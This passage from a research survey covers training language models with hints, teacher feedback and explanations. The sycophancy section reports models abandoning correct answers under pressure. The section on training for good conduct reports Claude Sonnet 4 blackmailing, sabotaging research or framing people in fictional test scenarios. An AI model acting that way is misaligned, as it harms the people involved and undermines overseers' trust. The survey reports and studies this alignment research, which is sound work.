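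Meanwhile, the hinted attempts kept producing at least as strong a signal as the unhinted ones, because a hint can keep turning groups of failed attempts into groups with both successes and failures. More and more of the training therefore goes into solving problems with help, which the team calls hinted reward shift. Giving the model several hints per failed problem made accuracy rise faster at first and then fall. With one hint, it rose more slowly but kept rising.

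Their remedy, HATCH, reduces the influence of hinted attempts as the model needs them less. Such a gradual reduction is called annealing. At each step the training program computes

share = groups with no success ÷ (groups with no success + mixed groups)

and multiplies the advantages of the hinted attempts by a constant times share⁵, up to a maximum of 1. With a constant of 1, the weight is 0.33 when failed groups make up 80% of the total and only 0.03 when they make up half. The model writes its own hints and earns a reward for useful ones. The program also removes any part of the hint-writing update that would make the model worse at solving problems.

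The next table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine mathematics tests, without hints.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| GRPO | 47.6 |
| HiLL | 49.4 |
| HATCH with a constant weight on hinted attempts | 45.0 |
| HATCH with a weight that falls in a straight line | 48.3 |
| HATCH | 53.8 |

With a constant weight, HATCH scored 2.6 points below GRPO, even though only HATCH had access to hints. Annealing the weight put HATCH 6.2 points ahead. The main results are averages over three runs that varied by less than a point, so these differences aren't noise.

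HATCH may need annealing more than other methods do. For each failed problem, it trains on the 32 attempts made with all four of its hints, while HiLL keeps only the 8 made with its best hint. HiLL used no annealing and still beat GRPO.

HATCH also supports SAGE's finding about fresh hints. It reached 48.8% with fixed hints from a 30-billion-parameter model and 50.2% with the learner's own up-to-date hints, even before the learner had any training in how to write them.

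Fading can also follow a fixed schedule. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to split each solution into pieces and score them by how hard they are to find and how much depends on them. The learner starts with the most valuable pieces and loses the least valuable remaining one at set intervals until it has none. In POPE, by contrast, the hint is always the opening of the solution, even if the difficult idea comes later. After training with scheduled fading, Qwen3-1.7B's average on six mathematics tests rose from 53.4% to 59.2%. The main results compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't separate the effect of the hints from that of reinforcement learning in general.

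### Paying less for success with help

Hints are a form of partial credit, since the model earns a reward for doing only part of the problem. The methods so far give the same reward for a success with a hint as for one without, whereas a teacher marking homework would probably give less credit for the hinted answer.

*SocraticPO* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller reward when the model succeeds only after receiving help. The model first attempts a question alone. If it fails, a teacher model reads the attempt and writes short guidance (closer to a critique than a hint), and the model tries once more. A correct first attempt earns 1, and a correct second attempt earns the average reward of the first attempts in the batch, which is 0.7 if 70% of them were right.

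The effect on training is larger than the difference between rewards of 1 and 0.7 suggests. Suppose the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone, then retries the other 30 with guidance and gets 15 right. The 130 attempts earn a total of 70 + 15 × 0.7 = 80.5, or about 0.62 on average. A success without help is then 0.38 above average, and a success with help only 0.08. If guidance led to a correct answer on all 30 retries, every guided attempt would earn 0.7, the average would also be exactly 0.7, and those successes would not be reinforced.

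The team trained Qwen3-4B on university-level questions in chemistry, physics, biology and materials science. The table shows accuracy on new questions from the same subjects, with two teachers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B as teacher | Qwen3.5-27B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full pay for success after guidance | 71.9 | 70.6 |
| Fixed pay of 0.8 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| Pay set by the first attempts | 75.0 | 76.2 |

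Reinforce++, an RL method with no teacher, scored 73.9%. When correct answers after guidance earned full reward, the model did worse than with no teacher, and the stronger teacher lowered its accuracy more than the weaker one. A fixed reward of 0.8 helped with both teachers, but the stronger teacher gave better results than the weaker one only when the reward depended on the model's first attempts. With full reward, the model's accuracy after guidance rose faster early on while its unaided accuracy lagged, which is the pattern HATCH was designed to prevent.

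SocraticPO's results warrant some caution. Its largest gains over GRPO and SDPO were in biology, which has only 50 test questions, and its overall lead over Reinforce++ is 2.4 points.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, put partial credit into the reward itself. Their training problems introduce an unfamiliar mathematical concept and ask three linked questions about it, each harder than the last. The model has to answer the third, and its hint is another model's solutions to the first two. A judge then checks the answer and scores the reasoning from 1 to 5. For a correct answer,

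reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × (reasoning score ÷ 4), up to a maximum of 1

A correct answer with a reasoning score of 3 earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its reasoning, so the attempt at 3(x − 2) = 12 that ended in x = 14/3 would still earn nothing for its two sound steps. This reward separates well-reasoned correct answers from lucky ones, but any help with near misses has to come from the hint.

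The team chose the strict rule because a looser one scored lower. When wrong answers could earn credit for their reasoning, the judge gave 34% of those answers a score of 3 or more, and the trained model solved 39.1% of the test problems instead of 45.7%. But the test has only 46 problems, so the difference is between 18 and 21 correct answers.

Tu and colleagues also ran a more useful control, which many studies of written feedback lack. They trained some models on hints that belonged to other problems, and some on the right hints in reverse order with the labels removed. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores without hints at test time.

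| Hints during training | Their own test problems | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 77.8 | 15.0 |
| Another problem's hints | 21.7 | 78.2 | 15.3 |
| The right hints, reversed and unlabelled | 26.1 | 80.8 | 17.7 |
| The right hints, in order | 34.8 | 84.5 | 22.0 |

Unrelated hints had almost no effect, so the gain came from the information in the hints about the problem. Two other models showed the same pattern. This is stronger evidence that content matters than the self-distillation experiments provide, because in those an unrelated solution often worked as well as the right one.

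The size of the gain is harder to believe. The models trained on only 105 problems. They also had hints throughout, which hurt performance in NuRL. Here the hints answer earlier questions rather than the one being asked, which may explain why the models didn't come to depend on them. Some measurements also disagree with other work. Tu and colleagues report 25.1% on AIME 2024 for SAGE's version of Qwen3-4B, while Liao and colleagues reported 58.1%, so the paper's large lead over SAGE on that test is weak evidence that its method is better.

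### New problems and new subjects

Nearly all of these gains are on new problems in subjects the models had trained on. The experiments with POPE, HATCH, H²R and the timetable method used mathematics for both training and testing, though the test problems were sometimes much harder. SocraticPO's test questions also came from its training subjects.

SAGE and HiLL trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which also cover other subjects. The table gives each method's lead over GRPO in points, and the "other" columns give the average lead across those two benchmarks.

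| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO (GPT-5.2's hints) | −0.4 | −2.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| SAGE | +2.0 | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| HiLL without the reliance factor | +1.8 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| HiLL | +2.7 | +2.2 | +3.1 | +3.6 |

HiLL's lead is about as large outside mathematics as within it, and the reliance factor helped in both cases. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, SAGE led GRPO by 1.3 points in mathematics and 0.7 elsewhere.

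These numbers are small, and both papers choose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, which inflates all the results. MMLU-Pro also includes mathematics and other subjects that involve calculation, so its average doesn't show whether law or history improved too. Some of the transfer is probably general exam technique. Plain GRPO on mathematics had already raised Llama's score on the two exams from 22.5% to 33.1%, and training on mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model that much science.

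NuRL's training set included science, so GPQA didn't test it on a new subject. Its best test of transfer is a set of puzzles about calendar dates. Llama scored 61.7% on these puzzles when trained with self-written hints, compared with 57.1% with GRPO, and OctoThinker scored 71.8% compared with 69.9%. Qwen3-4B, which already got over 92% right with GRPO, scored half a percentage point lower with the hints.

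## Training a model to use a teacher's feedback in conversation

With most of the methods so far, the model gets no critiques or hints after training. But people can keep commenting on a model's answers in ordinary use, so developers can also train a model to make better use of comments in the conversation. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, using a method called RL²F (reinforcement learning with language feedback).

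RL²F turns a problem with a checkable answer into a lesson:

1. The model being trained, called the student, attempts the problem.
2. If the checker accepts the answer, the student gets a reward of 1 and the lesson ends.
3. If not, a teacher model reads the attempt alongside the correct solution or, for code, the test results. It comments on the mistake without giving the answer.
4. The student tries again with the conversation in view. If it still hasn't succeeded at the turn limit, the reward is 0.

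The teacher can be a copy of the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Training then makes the student's turns in successful conversations more probable.

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, a companion paper with a nearly identical experiment, give more of the settings. GRPO compares eight conversations about the same problem, each with up to four attempts. A discount of 0.7 per turn favours early success, so by the usual formula a success on the fourth attempt is worth 0.7³, or about 0.34. (SocraticPO also pays less for success after help, but its aim is better unaided answers.)

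### One lesson

In one test problem, the student, Gemini 2.5 Flash after RL²F training, had to find how the solution of a wave equation behaves at a large distance s ahead of the wave. It first answered −1/s, which tends to zero. The teacher said it was wrong to assume that the solution must tend to zero. The student then looked for solutions that level off at another value and answered (√5 − 1)/2. The teacher pointed out that it had also assumed the solution has the form a + b/s. The student then examined solutions close to 1 and correctly answered 1 + 1/√s.

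Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash also began with −1/s. It repeated that answer after each of two comments from the teacher, the second time without any reasoning. The comments differed between the two conversations, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But it illustrates what Klissarov and colleagues call a lack of in-context plasticity, meaning the model doesn't change its answer in response to new information.

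Using feedback seems to be a separate ability from solving problems. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, paired thirteen open models as students and teachers without training any of them. On programming-contest problems, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% on the first attempt and 81% within ten attempts. Gemma4-31B started lower, at 58%, but reached 91%. On every task, differences between students explained at least 77% of the variation in improvement, while differences between teachers explained at most 13%.

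### Whether the teacher gives the answer away

A teacher that can see the solution might reveal it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) notes that tutoring models built to be helpful tend to reveal solutions too early. Klissarov and colleagues checked for this by searching the teacher's comments for the answer and having a language model judge them. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models.

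Weaker teachers leak more often. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in up to 5% of comments, depending on the teacher and on whether it could see the solution. At a 5% rate, if leaks are independent, a student that reads nine comments has a 37% chance of seeing at least one.

A comment can also give away nearly everything without stating the answer. In one of their conversations, about a coloured-grid puzzle, the teacher listed the correct rotation for each of the four arms of a cross. The student still had to draw the grid but no longer had to discover the rule.

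### What Gemma learned

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. They compared RL²F with SFT on written solutions and with single-turn RL, which rewards one attempt without any conversation. All three did about equally well on the first attempt. RL²F then pulled ahead, and its lead grew with each round of comments.

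The same thing happened on LiveCodeBench, where the teacher commented on the results of running the student's program. Single-turn RL on mathematics barely improved Gemma's attempts at any stage of the conversation. RL²F improved the later attempts, but in Cook and colleagues' version of the experiment, the first attempts were about as good as the untrained model's. So RL²F training on mathematics taught Gemma to make better use of comments on its code without making it better at programming unaided.

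To test whether RL²F's advantage came from generating more text in training, Cook and colleagues gave single-turn RL 32 attempts per problem instead of 8. The resulting model matched the conversation-trained model on the first attempt but then fell behind. A conversation-trained model that had four attempts per problem in training kept improving over ten, and training on code helped in conversations about mathematics. A stronger teacher made little difference during training, though it helped at test time.

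In another test, a simulated user revealed mathematics problems piece by piece. The untrained model solved 92.0% of the problems when it saw them whole and 62.7% when it got them in pieces. Single-turn RL raised these figures to 94.4% and 63.7%, and training on conversations raised them to 94.1% and 69.9%. The comments in training had all been corrections, so the larger gain on problems given in pieces is fairly good evidence that the skill of using feedback extends to other ways of receiving information.

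### What Gemini learned

The larger experiment trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of harder mathematics problems. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate class, the trained model almost matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro after several rounds of comments. Single-turn RL gave only a slight improvement.

Klissarov and colleagues then tested the model on 13 tasks outside mathematics. In three of them, a teacher commented on the model's attempts. The other ten had no teacher, but the model received new information at each turn, such as the coloured letters in Wordle.

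| Task | Teacher at test time | Untrained | Single-turn RL | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Editing code | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Decoding circuits | No | 17.9 | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| Finding out a user's preferences | No | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
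| Mazes | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Recommending films | No | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Only Connect Wall (grouping words) | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Poker | No | 36.8 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| Twenty Questions | No | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| Word chains | No | 36.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Wordle | No | 56.7 | 57.4 | 59.0 |

With a teacher, RL²F raised the average score by about 7 points, and two thirds of that gain came from the language puzzles. Without a teacher, RL²F averaged 53.5 across the ten tasks, compared with 48.8 for the untrained model and 48.3 for single-turn RL. The averages printed in the paper differ slightly from these and don't match its own task scores. Most of this gain came from mazes, word groups and circuits. The other seven tasks improved by only about 1 point on average, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the small gains in Poker and Wordle could be noise.

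This is still some of the broadest out-of-distribution evidence for any method that trains on written feedback, because the tasks differ from the training problems in subject, format and source of feedback. The gains that generalised were mostly in performance over several turns. The results don't show that RL²F improves the first answer to an ordinary question in a new subject.

### How much comes from trying again

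In the tests with a teacher, a problem counts as solved if any attempt within the limit is right. A student's score can therefore rise just because it tries something different each time. Cupiał and colleagues measured this effect by asking untrained models to revise their answers without giving them any comments. The table shows the average improvement from the first attempt to the tenth, in points.

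| Task | No comments | Model's own comments | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 |
| Codeforces | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 |
| Linguini | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 |

About half of the improvement with the best teacher was available without any comments. This matters for RL²F because the student can infer from receiving a comment that its answer is wrong. A model that learned only to abandon a rejected answer would beat one that keeps repeating it. Klissarov and colleagues give example conversations in which the trained model uses what the comments say, but they don't report how well it does when it retries without them. Testing the model with useful comments, with comments on a different problem and with only "try again" would separate the ability to use comments from the habit of abandoning a rejected answer.

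### Learning to be one's own teacher

Klissarov and colleagues also trained the student to predict the teacher's comments. The teacher could see the solution when writing each comment, but the student had to predict the comment from the conversation alone, so it had to learn to spot the mistake. Song and colleagues' RLTF-FM similarly trains a model to predict critiques.

At test time, the model alternated between attempting the problem and criticising its attempt, without seeing the solution. Training on the conversations made it much better at correcting itself, and predicting the comments was essential to this improvement. The trained model outscored a model that received comments from a teacher who could see the solution.

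That last result is surprising. One possible reason is that teachers can see a solution and still not give useful comments. Qiu and Agarwal found that teachers with the solution missed most of the mistakes in partial attempts. The scoring could also matter. If a problem again counts as solved once any attempt is right, the checker is still identifying the correct answer, which a person using the model alone would have to do themselves.

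Still, untrained models get little from their own criticism. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, it raised some models' scores by 1.5 to 6 points over plain retrying and lowered others. GPT-OSS-120B solved 61.5% of the Omni-MATH problems with its own comments and 67.8% without them. Learning to predict an informed teacher's comments may therefore give these models a skill they lack.

### When the criticism is wrong

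During RL²F training, the teacher comments only after the checker has rejected an answer, so the student never practises defending a correct answer and can safely treat every comment as a sign that it made a mistake. Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether this encourages sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user at the expense of the truth.

One of their own examples suggests that it might. The problem asks for a leading-order approximation to the solution of an equation containing a very small number ε. The solution is close to 1 for negative x and close to 1 + e^(1−x) for positive x, with a steep rise in between. The student's first formula joined these parts with a term that switches on at x = 0. The checker rejected the formula, and the teacher called that term incorrect. The student then wrote a smoother formula, which the checker accepted.

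But the rejected formula was also right. The largest difference between the two formulas shrinks in proportion to √ε. When ε is 0.0001, they differ by at most about 0.005, while the solution ranges from 1 to about 3.7. The untrained model also gave the rejected formula, rechecked it and kept it through two comments. The paper presents this as a failure to use feedback, but the model's answer was valid.

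Models often abandon correct answers, even when the critic offers no argument. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) told four small open models that a wrong answer was right and asked, "Are you sure?" Qwen3-8B abandoned 17% of its correct answers, Gemma-3-4B 50% and two Llama models more than 70%. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept 57% to 69% of its correct answers, depending on how the user challenged them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that could no longer see their first answers changed them up to 85% of the time after receiving opposing advice.

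These rates can't be compared directly, because the wording and the tasks differ. They also leave out the wrong answers that a challenge leads a model to fix. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

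Qwen3-4B answered 66.0% of exam questions correctly. After being told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The model evidently needed a longer reply to work through the question again. If the two rates for longer replies stayed the same, the challenge would reduce accuracy once initial accuracy exceeded about 76%, because the model would then lose more right answers than it gained.

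Newer models differ in whether they recheck their answers when challenged. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged six commercial models on arithmetic problems. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

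A mistaken teacher would usually give reasons, which can be harder to resist than a challenge without any. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17 circles. A reviewing model objected that some of the circles must coincide, citing a real theorem that didn't apply, and the solving model changed its answer to 7.

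### Training a model to weigh criticism

Training a model to keep its correct answers under pressure can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained models this way and tested them on a fact-checking dataset. The share of correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a passage with the right information also fell, by about 50 points. Training on both skills together worked better, though it improved both in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

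*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into the reward. The model answers a science question, reads a comment and answers again. The comment may oppose the answer, support it or ask the model to check it, and it carries no information about whether the answer is right.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
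| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

An ordinary reward for the final answer would not distinguish between the top two rows or between the bottom two. The next table shows the results as the team added parts of the method to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over chemistry, biology and earth science.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
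|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| Tuned rewards and more weight on the second answer | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| The same, plus a model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

Rewarding the four outcomes separately taught the model to correct more mistakes while abandoning fewer correct answers. The extra model in the last row raised accuracy again, but it nearly tripled the number of correct answers lost. With Qwen3.5-4B, the complete system lost 12% of its initially correct chemistry answers, compared with 3% for the untrained model. A model that is more accurate after criticism therefore isn't always less likely to defer to it.

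ReCrit's comments contain no specific arguments, so its results don't show whether the model would resist a plausible but mistaken critique like the one about the circles. RL²F could address this by having the teacher sometimes give convincing reasons against correct answers, and rewarding the student for keeping those answers.

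## Explanations that show which rule applies

When two rules fit every training example, such as "run right" and "reach the goal", scores can't show which one applies, but an explanation can. This is the most direct reason to expect explanations to change how a model generalises.

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for picking up the right object. In training, the right object is always a red ball and the others are blue squares.

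| Object | "Pick red things" | "Pick round things" |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball (training) | Pick | Pick |
| Blue square (training) | Leave | Leave |
| Red square (test) | Pick | Leave |
| Blue ball (test) | Leave | Pick |

The two rules agree on every training object and disagree on both test objects. In terms of probability,

odds of red over round, after training = odds before training × P(scores | red) ÷ P(scores | round)

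Both rules predict the same scores, so the scores do not change the odds between them. A learner that starts out favouring the colour rule by 4 to 1 still does after a million rewards, and it picks up the red square.

Now the teacher adds "because it is round" to a reward. Suppose a teacher who cares about shape always writes this, and a teacher who cares about colour writes it by mistake one time in twenty. The odds were 4 to 1 in favour of colour, and this one comment makes them 5 to 1 in favour of shape, so the learner picks up the blue ball instead.

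A single rewarded blue ball in training would also have shown, without an explanation, that the rule was about shape. Varying the examples is the main alternative to explaining them, and it worked for Lin and colleagues when they varied the rule stated in their training prompts. But a developer has to notice that colour and shape always went together before knowing to add a blue ball, whereas a teacher can write "because it is round" without noticing this.

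The calculation assumes that the learner treats the comment as evidence about the rule. A neural network might instead learn to write "because it is round" next to every red ball and keep choosing by colour.

### The odd-one-out experiments

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran nearly the same test at DeepMind in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train small neural-network agents that knew no language at the start. Each agent moved around a simulated room and had to pick up the odd one out from a group of objects, such as the only green object among purple ones.

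In the training rooms for the main test, the right object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture. In the test rooms, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents were trained with the same rewards plus explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. They chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whichever feature it was, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three unique objects.

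The agents learned to predict the explanations rather than read them, using the same kind of loss as SFT. The part of the network that predicted words shared a memory with the part that chose actions. Predicting the word "square" requires the memory to record shape, and the part that chooses actions can then use that record. Nothing in the training required the agents to act on their explanations, so predicting them is probably more like having one's attention drawn to something than like following advice. Giving the agents explanations to read didn't help, and could even interfere with the benefit of predicting them.

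The content of the explanations mattered. Explanations picked at random from all rooms did not help. Explanations about the right room that ignored what the agent had just done helped much less than comments on its own behaviour. Learning to reconstruct the whole image did not give the same benefit either, although an image contains far more information than a sentence.

Explanations also made a harder task learnable. In each episode, only one feature counted, and the agent had three trials to find out which, using a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture. A fourth trial, without the wand, was worth ten times as much. Agents with explanations learned to experiment and use the results, while agents without them did not learn the task.

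Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found that explanations also work when agents only imitate an expert instead of learning by trial and error. These agents, too, ended up choosing by whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. In the wand task, imitators that predicted explanations did as well on new combinations of features as on familiar ones. They also coped when all three features started in an arrangement that made experiments difficult, although at most two had started that way in any training episode. Imitators trained without explanations learned and generalised less readily.

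The team then described the wand task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features, such as colour and shape, ever counted. These episodes fit both the rule "use colour or shape" and the rule "find out which feature counts, then use it". In the test episode, the third feature counted. Chinchilla generalised to it only when the worked episodes included explanations or reasoning, and did so most reliably when they included both. It also wrote its own reasoning during the test, which may account for some of the gain. Its weights never changed, so the experiment shows only that explanations help while they are in the prompt.

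The evidence from the agents is cleaner than most evidence about written feedback, but a program that was never wrong wrote their explanations, and the agents needed many repetitions of similar sentences. Lampinen and colleagues also mention an earlier study of text tasks, in which Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal found that training models to produce explanations brought no improvement. A language model has already learned what "round" means, so it should learn more from one explanation than the agents did. It has also learned many more rules that could fit the same examples.

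### Reasons for each step

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, tested explanations on fine-tuned language models, using a task in which some arguments attack others and the model has to decide which to accept. If A attacks B and B attacks C, then A is accepted because nothing attacks it, B is rejected because A attacks it, and C is accepted because its only attacker has been rejected. The procedure repeats until no more arguments can be settled, and the rest stay undecided.

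The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 60,000 problems with 6 to 25 arguments each. Some models learned to explain every step before giving the answer, and others to give only the answer. On new problems with up to 25 arguments, the explanations made only a marginal difference. On problems with 26 to 35 arguments, the models trained with explanations got slowly worse as the problems grew, while the accuracy of the others dropped sharply, sometimes to 30%.

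The next table shows average accuracy (%) on the larger problems, including a version in which the explanations gave the result of each step but not the reason for it.

| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 68 | 58 |
| The result of each step, then the answer | 72 | 66 |
| The reason and the result of each step, then the answer | 85 | 80 |

The reasons helped more than the intermediate results did. This may be because several procedures give the right answers on small problems, and the reasons show which one the developer meant. But the models also write out the reasons at test time, which may help with the calculation itself. For example, "B has fallen" is a reason for accepting C, but it is also a fact the model has to look up before it can accept C. Asking the models trained on explanations for only the answer would separate the two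 effects. The larger problems are also just harder versions of the same task, so they are a milder test of transfer than the one with a red square and a blue ball.

Explanations may not be worth adding to every task. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that training on written reasons helps considerably on some difficult tasks, but helps less on simpler ones or even distracts the model. This fits the small difference Li and colleagues found within the training range.

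A judge model's choice can be ambiguous in a similar way, because it may prefer the better of two answers for its content or for its length and tone. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares judges' reasons with people's reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered agreement by 4% on familiar material and 7% in another domain. Training on the reasons as well prevented this drift towards shortcuts, and raised agreement by 12% on familiar material but only 1.4% in the other domain.

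### Reading an explanation and training on it

Chinchilla got its explanations in the prompt, but most methods aim to get the lesson into the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can generalize very differently from the same text depending on whether the text is in its prompt or it is trained on the text.

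One test used invented celebrities. A typical training sentence says that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", and the test question is who directed it. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had all the training sentences in its prompt, it picked the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was close to zero. Instead, it chose names that had come after a description in training.

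The gap was smaller in tests on an invented body of knowledge. Its 110 categories were based on real animals and objects but had nonsense names, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. Reading the text was still moderately better than fine-tuning on it. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts here, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. When the text gave only a category's parent category, the model struggled to infer the category's other properties with either method.

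The team's remedy was to have a model reason about the training text before the fine-tuning. They put the text in the model's prompt, asked it to rephrase and reverse individual sentences and to infer new facts by combining documents, and added the results to the training data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as putting the original text in the prompt, and on the other tests it often worked better. Preliminary experiments with an invented mathematical procedure showed a similar pattern. This is relevant to feedback because a critique usually teaches a procedure rather than a fact.

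This suggests that a developer should have the model read a sentence such as "the number outside a bracket multiplies everything inside it", apply it to many different equations, and then train the model on that work. A model fine-tuned on the sentence alone may learn to repeat it without using it on 5(y − 4) = 10. Self-distillation and training on revisions already do part of this, but usually only for the problem the feedback was about. The approach works only if the model can apply the explanation while reading it.

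That may be why reading explanations helped Chinchilla and Gemini but not the agents in the odd-one-out experiments, which had to learn language from scratch.

A sentence's position in the training text can reverse its effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts ask for Spanish, the model later uses less Spanish when it isn't asked to. This is likely because the prompt already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. Only prompts whose meaning fit the trained behavior had this effect, and the experiments covered only SFT. The result suggests that putting "choose round things" in every training prompt could teach a model to choose round things only when told to, whereas predicting "because it is round" made the odd-one-out agents rely more on shape.

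### Training on the reasons for good conduct

An example of good conduct can also fit more than one rule. If a model in training declines to blackmail an engineer, its choice fits both "don't blackmail engineers" and "don't use private information to force people to do things". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on good actions alone with training on good actions and the reasons for them.

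Their tests put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. For training, the team generated similar situations and kept only the answers in which the model behaved well. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, they told the model to think carefully about its role, be open and oppose deception, and then removed those instructions before training. They also built a set of ordinary conversations in which a user, not the model, faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

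| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good actions with reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with reasoning | 3 million | about 1% |

The small improvement in the second row is surprising, because every example in that set showed the model refusing to do almost exactly what it was tempted to do in the test. The advice set did as well as the largest set of similar situations with 1/28 of the text, even though the model only gave advice in training and had to act in the test. The advice set also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Training on situations close to the test lowered the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere, as one would expect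 if the model had learned the narrower rule.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions probably changed the tone and care of the answers as well as adding reasoning. In the advice set, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. A useful control would keep the same actions but attach reasons from other situations, like the random explanations that didn't help the odd-one-out agents.

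Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result from March 2026. The team trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents that describe AIs choosing well and explain why they avoid the alternative. They trained another copy on documents about AIs that choose badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks. The good documents led to better answers on multiple-choice questions similar to those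 documents. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the two copies scored about the same. In tests where the model acted with tools, neither copy differed significantly on average from a model trained on no such documents.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents came from an existing collection of fictional AI scenarios, and its later training deliberately left out safety, whereas Anthropic's later training included it. OpenAI also gave reasons in both sets of documents, so it didn't compare reasons with actions alone. But its result shows that text about good conduct, even text that gives reasons, doesn't reliably change what a model does.

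### Scores that reward good conduct

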